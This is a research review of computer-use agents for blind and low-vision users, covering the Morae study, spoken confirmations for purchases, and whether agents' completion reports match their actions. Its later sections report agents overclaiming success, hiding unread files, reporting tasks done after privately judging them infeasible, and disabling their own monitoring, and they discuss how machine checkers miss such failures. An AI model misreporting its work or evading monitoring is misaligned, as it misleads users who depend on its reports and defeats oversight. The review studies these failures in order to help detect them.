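Morae plays a clicking sound when it selects a button or link, and a typing sound when it enters text. It plays a separate tone when it needs an answer and another sound when an action has succeeded. These sounds are shorter than spoken messages, so a listener can follow the agent's progress while reading something else.

When Morae pauses, it builds a small form for the choices the user still has to make. If someone asks for the fastest flight between two cities, the form might have radio buttons for a one-way or return ticket and for the travel class, and a text field for the date. Each choice has a heading, so screen-reader users can jump between them. Morae also lists the values that the website has already filled in. Users can type a reply instead, but the form is easier when several choices are open because they don't have to remember them all.

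Morae confirms when it has finished. The user can then request a visual check of the result by a second model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The field-study interviews also produced the idea of a closing message such as "Page numbers added—accept or undo?", with links to the changes.

### Ten people and three agents

Ten people, seven totally blind and three legally blind, took part in two-hour sessions over Zoom. All had extensive experience with screen readers and AI tools, but none had used a computer-use agent. They used three agents in varying order: Morae, OpenAI's Operator and an updated version of TaxyAI, the browser agent from the field study. TaxyAI was the baseline and ran on the same GPT-4o model as Morae.

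On Target's website, participants had to add the highest-rated beer to the cart, find the details of a brand's latest video game deal and buy the best-selling shorts. In Google Calendar, they turned off a notification, added an event and changed an existing one. In Google Docs, they reviewed recent edits, inserted page numbers and added a block of code.

| Average per participant | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
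|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of nine | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched the participant's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Time per task | 129 seconds | 87 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Awareness of the agent's actions (1 to 7) | 6.2 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Awareness of the results (1 to 7) | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Confidence in using the agent alone (1 to 7) | 6.6 | 5.5 | 2.2 |

All ten participants preferred Morae. It completed 61% of their tasks and Operator completed 43%, although the two had almost tied in the earlier test without users. One likely reason is that the earlier test stopped when the agent paused, whereas here the agent could use the participant's answer to finish the task. These nine tasks may also have left more choices open than the larger set they came from.

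Participants took 43 seconds longer per task with Morae than with Operator, mainly because they were making choices, but they also completed more tasks. If the average times include failed attempts, participants spent about 212 seconds per completed task with Morae, 200 with Operator and 193 with TaxyAI. By that measure Morae was only slightly slower, even before counting the time users lose when they discover a failure later.

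Peng and colleagues also measured how varied participants' choices were, using entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of choosing each option. The score is zero if everyone ends up with the same option. With base-2 logarithms, which are common for this measure, three equally popular options score 1.58. Morae scored 1.58, Operator 0.86 and TaxyAI 0.22, so people who used TaxyAI nearly always ended up with the same option. An agent that picked at random would also score highly, so variety alone doesn't show that people got what they wanted. Morae's higher number of preference-matching choices is better evidence of that.

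The participants appear to have done the same nine tasks with every agent, since the average numbers of tasks completed with each agent add up to 12, which is more than nine. A participant who had learned from Morae that several beers shared the top rating could then have given Operator a more precise command, which would have narrowed the gap between the agents. Other features of the study favoured Morae, because its designers ran the trial and several rating questions concerned choice and control, which they had built Morae to provide.

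### Feeling informed and catching errors

Participants rated their awareness of results with Morae at 6.4 out of 7, yet an average of 3.5 of their nine tasks were unsuccessful. The study did not test whether they knew which tasks had failed, and someone who believes a success sound will feel well informed even if it plays after a failed task.

One participant said, "With Operator, I often felt uncertain about whether my requested changes took effect." Operator completed fewer than half the tasks, so this doubt was reasonable. In experiments with sighted supervisors, clearer displays made people more confident but did not clearly help them catch more errors, and Morae's sounds could have the same effect. Researchers could test this by asking participants after each task whether it had worked and what had changed, then comparing the answers with the recordings. They could also plant mistakes,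 such as a calendar event on the wrong day.

Participants had to rely on Operator's own report of the result because their screen readers could not read its streamed screenshots. TaxyAI worked in a local browser, where a screen reader could read the page, yet participants rated their awareness of its results at 2.6, compared with 4.6 for Operator. In the field study, TaxyAI's list of steps had seldom made clear whether an action had worked. Being able to inspect a page may not help much if the agent doesn't indicate when to look or what has changed.

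The trial can't show which of Morae's features caused the difference in results, because Morae added pauses, forms, sounds and a final confirmation all at once compared with TaxyAI. Peng and colleagues do not report how often participants requested the visual check or how often it was correct. One participant wanted Morae to give a confidence level for the options it suggested, to help them decide when to explore the page themselves.

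### Sounds and delays

From a click sound, the listener can tell what kind of action the agent took, but not what it clicked. A user would hear the same sound whether the agent chose lime or lemon water. The pre-ticked subscription box would make no sound, because the agent never touches it. OLLA's audio feedback had the same weakness, since a task missing one step could still sound like a success.

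Sounds are more useful for indicating whether the agent is working, waiting for an answer, finished or stuck. Without them, a long silence could mean any of these. Perplexity's Comet browser gave no sound during the long delay that Colazzo and Anzillotti observed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied what 15 people with visual impairments would need from AI visual assistance, and a fast response was one of the three main requirements. When a computer-use agent can't respond quickly, it can report that it is still working.

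*Touching or Chatting* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people learn about charts, describes a chat interface designed for screen readers. New replies and status messages such as "AI is thinking" appear in a hidden live region, a part of the page whose changes a screen reader announces. Every message starts with a hidden label, "You said" or "Assistant said". The user's messages and the assistant's have different heading levels, so a listener can jump between them. The researchers refined these features with a blind co-author.

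An agent could organize its messages in the same way, with each question under its own heading so that a user who missed it could find it again. Developers can also choose whether an announcement interrupts the screen reader or waits until it has finished speaking, and routine progress messages should wait. People will also want different amounts of sound. One participant in Morae's trial asked for customizable audio, and another suggested vibration.

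### Shopping by voice

In *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2026) observed 12 Korean adults shopping on the Naver Shopping website. All were totally blind or had severe low vision, and none had been born with their impairment. They spoke their requests, a researcher typed them in, and OpenAI's Operator did the shopping. Studies like this, in which a person does part of the system's work, are called Wizard-of-Oz studies. Each participant shopped for 50 minutes and then gave an hour-long interview.

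Participants could comfortably handle about three products at a time, fewer than the five that earlier research on voice interfaces had suggested. They wanted the name, price and rating first, and further details only on request. They found it hard to ask open-ended questions about products they couldn't see, so they liked the agent to list the options, such as the available styles of jeans.

These preferences suit the sparkling water, because only three flavours share the lowest price. If 12 did, an agent that read out only three would already have chosen for the user, so it should also mention the other nine and explain how it picked the three, for example by rating.

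A spoken reply leaves nothing on a screen to look back at, and participants repeatedly asked for a double-check before the agent added something to the cart. Shin and colleagues advise phrasing these checks as statements rather than questions. An agent might say, "I'm adding one pack of lime sparkling water, at $4.99, to your cart", instead of asking, "Shall I add it?" The statement includes the details the user needs to catch a mistake.

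However, if a statement doesn't require an answer, the agent may go ahead when the user hasn't heard it. That is acceptable when the agent adds an item to a cart, because the user can remove it later, but too risky for a payment. The study left out actual payment, so its advice on phrasing doesn't settle how an agent should ask for approval to pay.

Because a person typed the requests, the study also had no speech-recognition errors. A real voice agent might transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty", and the confirmation could be the user's last chance to correct it. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include people who were born blind or had mild low vision. Their study is also qualitative, so it shows what people asked for while shopping but does not measure whether a limit of three options or a particular phrasing helps them avoid mistakes.

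### Talking to a website

*Conversational AI for Digital Accessibility*, by Esposito, Lanzilotti and colleagues, reports an experiment with 30 blind and low-vision participants that compared screen readers with browsing by conversation, where the user directs each step. The paper presents conversational browsing as an alternative to powerful autonomous tools that users do not consider safe.

*Participatory Design for Creating Conversational Agents to Improve Web Accessibility*, a 2024 workshop paper from the same project by Costabile, Lanzilotti and colleagues, appears to describe the design of this experiment. Each participant uses both a screen reader and ConWeb, a program that divides a web page into a tree of sections and lets the user explore them by conversation. Participants do four tasks on the website of the Italian city of Bari: finding out how to book an appointment, which services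 people visit most, how to request an identity card and how to pay the waste tax.

Participants only have to find out how to pay the tax. They don't pay it, book the appointment or submit anything else. The experiment therefore compares two ways of finding information, but it can't show whether conversation helps people catch a mistake before they pay, book or submit something.

An earlier pilot of ConWeb offers some guidance on how to present a long message. Its four participants liked hearing text in short segments and being able to pause and go back to an earlier one. Three of them completed their tasks on Wikipedia, while the fourth needed more specific replies. *Leveraging LLMs for Voice-Based form Filling on the Web* (Piro, Di Fede and colleagues, 2026), a later demonstration, extends ConWeb to web forms, where errors can have consequences.

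In *Conversational Web Browsing*, Piro, Verma and Matera (2025) collected guidelines from 22 publications on voice interfaces and web accessibility, only one of which had validated its own guidelines. Some of the guidelines apply directly to confirmations. The user should be able to review information before submitting it, reverse a submission, skip parts of the conversation and hear the last message again.

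### Guidance instead of delegation

An assistant can also avoid part of the checking problem by leaving the actions to the user. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents AskEase, an add-on for the NVDA screen reader that gives step-by-step instructions. A user who gets stuck opens a dialog and asks a question. AskEase automatically collects a screenshot with the current control highlighted, a structured description of the screen, the screen reader's recent speech and the conversation so far, and it looks up the program's documentation. It then gives keyboard instructions that don't rely on visual cues such as colour or position.

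Twelve screen-reader users tried unfamiliar tasks with AskEase and with their usual tools, such as search engines and AI assistants. They completed more tasks with AskEase and reported less effort, frustration and physical demand. The study did not compare AskEase's instructions with an agent that does the task itself, so it does not show which would serve them better.

Instructions make checking easier because the user hears the program's response to each step and decides whether to press the final button. The user can still follow a wrong instruction or jump past a subscription box without hearing it. They also do the work a computer-use agent would have done for them, although with less searching for the right control.

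An agent could combine delegation with guidance by finding the water and putting it in the cart, then helping the user review the checkout page and place the order themselves. Morae already provides some guidance of this kind, with shortcuts for the user's own screen reader. One participant in its trial said it guided him clearly through inserting page numbers, while the other agents left him guessing how to do it himself. None of these trials tested a handover at payment.

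### A confirmation for the sparkling water

Suppose the user has chosen the lime water and asks the agent to order it. The subscription box is still ticked. Just before the committing step, the agent plays its tone for a question and presents this message:

> I have not placed the order yet. The shop has set it to repeat every month, which you did not ask for. The order is for one 8-pack of Lime Sweetened Sparkling Water, delivered to 12 Elm Street. The total is $4.99 today, then $4.99 each month, charged to your Visa ending 4417. You can make it a single order, accept the monthly order, change something else, open the cart, hear this again or cancel. I will wait for your answer.

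The message takes about 15 seconds to hear at 300 words a minute. The trials support some of its features, but others are untested inferences.

| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A distinct tone before the question | Part of Morae, but its trial did not test the tone separately |
| Disclosing defaults | Part of Morae, and one participant praised it, but again without a separate test |
| Using a statement to give the details | Recommended by Shin and colleagues for adding items to a cart, not for payments |
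| Starting with the unrequested subscription | Inference from how people approve requests without reading them |
| Reading important values exactly | Inference from mistakes in which an AI interpreted a value wrongly |
| Repeating and reviewing | Published guidelines, and the preferences of ConWeb's four pilot participants |
| Waiting for an explicit answer | Inference from the ways a listener can miss a message |

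The user learns from the first sentence that there is still time to stop. The subscription comes next because a user who has approved many similar requests may answer before the message ends. Shin and colleagues' participants wanted the name, price and rating first, but they were comparing products. This user has already chosen one and mainly needs to know what differs from what they expect. If there were no subscription, the message could begin with the product and the total.

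The product name, quantity, total, card and address are the details most likely to cause trouble if wrong. The agent's software should copy them exactly from the checkout page instead of letting the model rephrase them. This would avoid mistakes like Seeing AI's misreading of "10/01". For an email, the confirmation should include the recipient's full address, since two contacts may have the same name.

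Users also need to read these values at their own pace, so the message should appear as text, one value per line, as well as in speech. Blind users who helped Chen and colleagues design AskEase recommended putting each step in its own list item, so that they could skim by line or read a line character by character. The same layout would let someone check a street number in braille.

The message identifies the shop as the source of the monthly default, so the user knows that neither they nor the agent chose it. Listing every default on the page would be tedious, so a reasonable rule is to mention only those that cost money, repeat, share personal information or conflict with the request. Ideally, the agent would have raised the subscription on the product page, and the confirmation would be a second chance to catch it.

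If the user says "Make it a single order," the agent should untick the subscription box and ask for confirmation again before placing the order. Shops often give subscribers a discount, so the price may change, and without a second confirmation the user would be approving a price they had never heard. This confirmation should be shorter than the first and begin with the change: "Now a single order. Total $5.49."

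The cart should open in the user's own browser, with the cursor at the relevant item, so that they can check the page with their screen reader instead of relying on the agent's description. The confirmation should still be there when they return from the cart. An agent that works in a remote browser may be unable to offer this check.

Escape should cancel, because users already know that it closes dialogs. The agent should then say what remains, as in "Cancelled. Nothing ordered. The water is still in your cart." Users also shouldn't be able to approve the order by accident. If the confirmation moved keyboard focus to the payment button, someone writing an email in another window could buy the water by pressing Enter for a new line. Playing the tone and letting users go to the message when they are ready is safer.

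### Why silence is not consent

Some agents give the user a short time to object. Peng and colleagues describe CowPilot, a web agent with buffer periods in which the user can step in and correct it. This can work for someone who can see on the screen what the agent is about to do. But if the agent continues when the time runs out, it treats no response as approval.

A blind user may not respond because they turned the sound down, pressed a key that cut off the screen reader's speech, or are in another program. They may also still be reading the message in braille, or inspecting the cart as the agent suggested. The agent can't distinguish any of these from agreement. A time limit also puts the most pressure on people who check most carefully, because listening to each value takes longer than glancing at it.

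Morae's instructions avoid this problem by ending the agent's run when it asks for a choice, so the agent takes no further action until the user replies. An agent should also ask and then stop before it makes a payment or sends a message. If the website logs the user out or the offer expires while the agent is stopped, the user may have to start again, but they won't have bought anything they didn't want. If the user replies an hour later, the agent should check the page again and read out anything that has changed before it places the order.

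## What agents' reports leave out, and whether another machine can check them

After an agent places an order, the user usually learns the result from the completion report. The model writes this report, as well as its plan and its comments during the task. The software around the model keeps a separate action log, adding an entry each time the model clicks, types or runs a command, so the model does not control the log's contents or wording.

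Some agents mix their actions and reasoning in one list of steps, as the agent did in the field study by Peng and colleagues. A listener needs to know which is which, because "Clicked Save" in a log records a click, while "The file is now saved" is the model's conclusion.

The log is incomplete too, because it records what the agent attempted but not whether the attempt worked, and it has no entry for a subscription box that the agent left ticked. It is also reliable only if the agent can't alter or disable it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one had later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

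### How much a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared reports with logs in a collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They measured omission, which is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. They also measured recoverability, which is how well a reader, in this case a language model, could reconstruct the log from the report alone.

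Suppose an agent's log for the sparkling water has ten entries:

1. Type "sweetened sparkling water"
2. Press Enter
3. Read the results
4. Click "Sort by price"
5. Read the sorted results
6. Click the first product
7. Read the product page
8. Click "Add to cart"
9. Click the cart icon
10. Read the cart

The agent reports, "I sorted the results by price and added the cheapest one to your cart." This report refers to two of the ten entries, 4 and 8, so omission is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

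To measure recoverability, the reader lists the types of action the report implies, without guessing at others. Here that would be two clicks. Both are right, so precision is 1, but the log has ten actions, so recall is 0.2. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and would be 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Here it is 2 × 1 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2), or 0.33.

In the coding sessions, omission averaged 0.906, meaning reports referred to about one action in eleven. Recoverability averaged 0.202, so the reader could recover about a fifth of the log.

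These figures sound worse than they are, because both measures largely reflect report length. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so even "I edited all 12 files" would match a single edit. Such a report would score at least 0.93 for omission, however well the agent chose its claims. A listener would not want a report that covered all 59 actions.

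Leaving out routine steps may also do no harm, since users don't need to hear that the agent pressed Enter. The important facts about the water are that three flavours shared the lowest price and that the shop had ticked a subscription box. The agent could have seen both while reading the results and the product page, but they aren't actions, so even a report that mentioned all ten entries could leave them out.

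Reports left out about as much when the work had gone well as when it hadn't. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so users can't treat a brief report as a warning sign. All of this evidence comes from coding agents, and most of the sessions used Claude Code. Shopping and form-filling involve different actions, and usually fewer, so the figures for those tasks could differ considerably.

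### Reports that follow the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents often departed from their plans, abandoning an average of 28% of their stated steps. They tested whether the agents' reports described the plan or the work they had done. For each session, they calculated the share of the report's steps that appeared in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in the same order in the log.

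For example, a coding agent plans to read, edit and test a file, but never runs the test. It then reports that it edited and tested the file. Both reported steps are in the plan, but only one is in the log, so the result is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive result means the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

The median across all sessions was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work (correlation 0.55). The comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading and editing, so it cannot show that any particular claim was false. It also does not show why the drift occurred.

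This kind of drift would be especially misleading for someone who had approved the plan. If an agent proposes to sort by price, finds that the control doesn't work and takes the first result instead, the user may still hear that it sorted by price. Because the report matches the plan they approved, they would have little reason to question it.

### How often reports are wrong

A short report can still be accurate. However, when Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from the same collection of coding sessions with the records of the work, they found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 100 of those contained more than one. They describe the comparison in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*.

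They also analysed 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, though in some cases the agent had done some real work. Two of the reports contained enough truth to pass a quick check. In one, an agent converted a form to use drop-down lists and reported that all the changes were in place, but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes. In the other, an agent reported that its fix was live and healthy, but the health check had run on the previous version.

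Agents also mislead by omission. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and explain how they had scoped the review. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The agent claimed to have done a complete review in 53% of those incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in only 20%. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, so these rates should not be applied to a short shopping task.

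Models misled in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left files unread, it falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of cases and admitted the gap in the rest. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in only 10% of cases but did not mention the unread files in 66%, which would leave a listener no better informed than a false claim would. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed more of the defects planted in the files, 58% compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

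Training may be part of the cause. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that if graders judge an agent largely by its final message, a report that admits to partial work may score lower than one that claims success.

The problem also occurs outside coding. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested a computer-use agent on 361 everyday desktop tasks. The agent failed 71, claimed success on 64 of those, and never used the option to declare failure. Its private reasoning sometimes disclosed more than its reports. In one failed run, the agent wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then reported that it was done. This agent's reports of success were correct 81% of the time, compared with 45% for a weaker agent on the same tasks.

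### Checking while the work is under way

One remedy is for the software around the model to gather evidence after each action, so that the final report does not depend on the model's memory. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes a set of tools for desktop agents that does this. After any action that changes something, the agent reads the interface again and looks for a sign that the action worked, such as a newly ticked checkbox, a closed dialog or a new item in a list. If the evidence is weak, TACTILE records this instead of treating the step as confirmed. It also divides risky actions into locating, drafting, verifying and submitting, so that the agent checks its work before submitting it.

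TACTILE uses the accessibility tree where it can, which suits blind users because their screen reader can announce the same control and state that the agent checked. With TACTILE, OpenAI's Codex agent completed 50% of a set of Mac tasks, up from 41%. More accurate clicking could explain much of that gain, so the gain does not show how often the checks catch a mistake. Step-by-step checks can also miss a mistake when every action has worked, such as when an agent adds the water to the cart with the subscription still ticked.

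Morae's optional visual check comes at the end instead. Because a Google model inspects the work of an OpenAI model, the two are probably less likely to make the same mistake. But the check helps only users who think to ask for it, and it covers only what is visible. *OpenComputer* (2026) notes that many conditions for success lie in a program's stored data and do not appear in screenshots. For example, a document can look right on the screen even though the agent has not saved it.

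### How often machine checkers are wrong

Researchers have built machine checkers mainly to train and grade agents, but a product could use one to check an agent's work for the user. The most dangerous error is a false positive, in which the checker approves a failed task. A blind user who hears that a second system confirmed the result has even less reason to look for the mistake.

Two studies measured how well automated checkers judge the work of computer-use agents. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared their Universal Verifier with two older checkers on 246 web tasks that people had judged. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a checker that can open files and query databases as well as look at the screen. They compared its verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own scoring programs for tasks in phone, desktop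 and scientific software.

| Checker | Study | Failed tasks it approved | Successful tasks it did not approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | Rosset and colleagues | 45–60% | 12–24% |
| WebJudge | Rosset and colleagues | 22–40% | 12–33% |
| Universal Verifier | Rosset and colleagues | 1–8% | 31–32% |
| A model judging in one pass | Sun and colleagues | 15–28% | 25–40% |
| A program written by a model for each task | Sun and colleagues | 17–26% | 15–28% |
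| VeriCUA | Sun and colleagues | 5–14% | 12–40% |

The ranges cover the task sets within each study. The two studies used different tasks and standards of success, so their rows are not directly comparable. In both, though, the better checkers approved far fewer failures.

The Universal Verifier lists the requirements in the user's request before it sees what the agent did, so it can't tailor them to the result. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each requirement and gives them precedence over the agent's claims. A separate pass looks for unrequested side effects, such as extra items in a cart. The design evidently mattered as well as the model, because when the researchers gave the older checkers the same GPT-5.2 model, those checkers approved fewer failures but rejected many more successes in most cases.

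VeriCUA separates "attested" evidence, such as a saved file or a screenshot taken after an action, from "asserted" evidence, such as the agent's message that it has finished. It can use an assertion to decide where to look, but never as proof that the agent met a requirement. When the evidence is inconclusive, VeriCUA gives no verdict, as happened in 18% to 30% of tasks. It rejected about 80% of false claims of completion.

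Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and reports success on all 100. At VeriCUA's rates for desktop tasks, a checker would approve about 57 of the successes and three of the 20 failures. The user could then check only the 40 tasks it did not approve, 17 of which had failed. If they caught all 17, three failures would remain instead of 20, and they would have 60 fewer tasks to check. But they would find nothing wrong with 23 of the 40 they checked. A better agent's remaining failures might also be harder for a checker to detect.

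These checkers can also apply a different standard of success from the user's. Rosset and colleagues define success as what a reasonable user would consider done, with emphasis on the main purpose of the request. A cart containing lime water might pass, since the user asked for the cheapest and lime was among the cheapest. The search for side effects might catch the subscription, but only if a screenshot showed the box and the checker attributed the subscription to the agent.

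Checkers seem more useful when they point to a specific problem. Rosset and colleagues had people judge tasks on their own, then showed them the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores. People changed 17% of their judgements about the outcome, nearly always from success to failure after the verifier had identified something they had missed. Some may have deferred to the verifier, but a specific problem at least gives a blind user something to check, such as the quantity in the cart.

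### A judge that believed the agent

A machine checker can fail badly even when it has the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported claims in agents' reports that simple matching rules could not classify. They then coded 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. They found 63 unsupported, but the model had accepted 37 of those. It had rejected only seven of the 36 supported claims.

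In one unsupported case, an agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained only text searches through the test files and no test run. In another, an agent reported creating a request to merge its changes, but the log contained no command to do so. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts, because without the hand coding those verdicts would have led them to believe that agents' claims were far better supported than they were.

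Confident wording may contribute to this kind of leniency. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five model judges on thousands of agent runs and found that none could reliably tell false completions from real ones. Their best score on one benchmark was 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges relied on confident closing language instead of checking what had changed. Simple programs that counted words scored 0.83.

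Yang and colleagues had more success with FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and a list of ways reports go wrong. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in a set of coding reports, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Given the same records but only a one-line request, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its flags were right. Model judges can work well, but their accuracy varies so much that a product's makers should measure it on their own agent's failures before telling users that a result has been checked.

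A program could partly check some claims without using a model. If an agent reports that it submitted a form, the log should contain a click on Submit or an equivalent action. If the log contains no such action, that is strong evidence that the report is false, but finding one would show only that the agent tried to submit the form.

### What makes a check independent

The blind spreadsheet users who asked a second AI sometimes found that both models had made the same mistake. This can also happen when one model checks another's actions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two kinds of judge from different vendors. Raising the language models' reasoning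 effort did not remove the overlap.

Adding more judges therefore helps less than one might expect from their number, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out. If they all make mistakes on the same tasks, the user hears a unanimous but wrong verdict.

A false-positive rate measured on an agent's real failures already reflects any errors the agent shares with the checker, but it applies only to that agent and that checker. The human-judged tasks in Rosset and colleagues' study all came from Fara-7B, a small agent. A checker running on GPT-5.2 might miss a larger share of the mistakes made by an agent also running on GPT-5.2, because the two would be more likely to misread the same page in the same way.

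Using another developer's model as the checker is one way to reduce shared errors, but gathering new evidence may matter more. In Sun and colleagues' tests on live software, the agent and the checker, VeriCUA, ran on the same Gemini model. VeriCUA still approved about half as many failures as a one-pass judge on phone and desktop tasks, and under a quarter as many on scientific software, because it gathered evidence itself instead of judging only what it received.

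*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro that submitted a request to return an item. The researchers had arranged for it to receive a forged success message. Without checking the order's status, the agent reported that it had finished. A second model that received the same message could easily have agreed that the task was done. Either model could have discovered the failure by opening the order page.

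For the sparkling water, an independent checker would work from the user's original words, without seeing the agent's report. It would reopen the cart, read the price, quantity and purchase type from the page, and compare the cart's contents with what was there before the task. It would also search for the water again, which is the only one of these checks that could reveal the tie between flavours.

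An independent alarm can also ignore the result and monitor how the agent behaves. Kumar and colleagues built one that tracks signs such as how much text the agent generates, whether it keeps changing its approach and how unusual the screen changes look. It flagged 42% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before they ended, and raised a false alarm in about 7% of successful ones. After the runs had ended, the amount of text alone identified failures almost as well, because failed runs were on average 2.4 times as long. A blind user can do a rough version of this test by treating an unusually long run as a reason to check. That would miss quick failures, and it would miss the subscription because nothing about that run would seem unusual.

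### What to say aloud

A completion report for a listener has to be short, but the coding studies suggest that a model left to itself will not necessarily keep the right parts. This is a bad report on the water:

> Success! I have completed your request. I typed "sweetened sparkling water", pressed Enter, sorted the results by price, clicked the first product, clicked Add to cart, opened the cart and checked that everything was correct. You now have the cheapest sweetened sparkling water.

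This report mentions seven of the ten actions in the log, including pressing Enter, so its omission is 0.3, much better than the 0.8 of the one-sentence report. But it leaves out the three steps in which the agent read the results and the product page, where it could have noticed the tie and the monthly subscription charge. "Checked that everything was correct" doesn't indicate what the agent compared with what, so the user can't judge whether the check was any good.

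A better report would be:

> I have put one 8-pack of Lime Sweetened Sparkling Water, at $4.99, in your Target cart and have not ordered it. Target has set it to repeat every month, which you did not ask for, and I have left that unchanged. I chose lime because it had the highest rating, and lemon and berry cost the same. I have not checked whether a single pack costs more. You can say "remove it" to take it out of the cart, or "single order" to stop the monthly repeat. The cart is open in your browser, with the cursor on the water.

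This report takes about 20 seconds to hear at 300 words a minute, compared with nine for the bad one. It starts with the outcome, including that the agent has not ordered anything, because a listener may stop there. It then gives the exact product, quantity and price, copied from the page as in a confirmation.

The subscription, which differs from the request, comes next because it costs money every month. The flavour, which the agent chose for the user, follows. Ideally, the agent would have asked about both earlier, but the user can still change them before paying.

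In the report, the agent also states what it did not check. Yang and colleagues recommend that reports give the evidence for a claim and state what remains unverified, but they have not tested whether this changes readers' decisions. They also warn against hedging so much that the report obscures what the agent did achieve. If every report ended with "Please check that everything is correct", listeners would soon ignore the request. A statement such as "I have not checked whether a single pack costs more" gives them something specific to check.

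The last two sentences explain how to undo the action and where to find the evidence. If the agent had placed the order, it should give the order number and any deadline for cancelling, and could point to the shop's order email.

If there was only one flavour and no subscription, the report could be a single sentence with the product and price. But if the report doesn't mention a subscription, the user can't tell whether there was none or the agent did not look. Adding "I compared the cart before and after, and only the water changed" partly resolves this in a few seconds. The agent should say this only if the software made the comparison, and it would still not cover the flavours.

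If the agent has not finished the task, its report should start with that, as in "I filled in six of the eight boxes and have not submitted the form." The report should also start with any disagreement between a machine checker and the agent. If the checker agrees, the report should state what the checker examined. "A separate check found one 8-pack in the cart, but did not look at the subscription" is more useful than "Verified", which might lead the user to skip the one check they needed to make.

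The agent can leave everything else out of its report until the user asks. *Beyond Alternative Text* proposes this approach for scientific documents, where a short description may leave out what a blind reader needs and an exhaustive one takes too long to hear. Its software stores a lot of detail but retrieves only what is relevant to a question. An agent could likewise keep its log and the text of each page it visited, so that it could answer questions such as "What were the other flavours?"

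But stored evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When the researchers tested four small language models with their prototype, some answers were wrong or incomplete. So for a price, an address or the state of a checkbox, the agent should read out the saved text word for word and name the page it came from.

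## What products, standards and outside records offer

A user who doubts an agent's report can check it in other ways. The product may stop before a payment or keep a history, the website may announce what has happened, and a shop or bank may send its own record. The evidence on these safeguards and records comes mostly from help pages and technical standards, which show what a company promises or a rule requires, but not how well the safeguards and records work for someone using a screen reader.

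### What four companies promise

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all offer agents that operate a web browser, but they set different limits on what the agent may do alone. The comparison below uses their help pages from between August and November 2026: OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, and Microsoft's page on Browse with Copilot, the agent in its Edge browser. The rule on financial sites comes from Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*.

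| | OpenAI's cloud browser | Google's auto browse | Claude in Chrome | Browse with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Asks for confirmation in the chat | May ask the user to take over and pay | Prohibited | Asks for the user's attention and supervision |
| Sending a message | Asks if the action could be hard to reverse | Aims to ask for confirmation | Asks in manual mode, but may not in automatic mode | Asks for the user's attention and supervision |
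| Sensitive sites | No separate rule about watching | Aims to ask before opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data | Asks before opening financial sites | Asks the user to monitor or take control on sites such as banking and email |
| Taking over | Through a link to the remote browser | Through a button on the agent's tab | In the user's own Chrome | In the agent's tab, at any time |
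| History | Progress appears in the conversation | Chats in Gemini's activity page, visited sites in Chrome's history | A list of past permissions | A record of the work with screenshots, which Microsoft keeps for up to 30 days |

Suppose an agent has put the sparkling water in the cart but left the monthly subscription ticked. Claude has to leave the purchase to the user. Google's agent should hand control to the user at payment, and if it is working in the user's own browser, their screen reader can read the checkout page. OpenAI's agent asks about the purchase in the chat, which is easier to reach than a checkout page, but the order is in a remote browser, so the user hears the agent's description of it. OpenAI offers a link to take control of that browser but doesn't say whether a screen reader can read what opens. Its earlier agent, Operator, streamed pictures that a screen reader could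 not read.

Any of these limits may fail. Google warns that its agent may complete a purchase without permission, add the wrong quantity or report that a task is done when it is not. Google also makes the user responsible for such mistakes.

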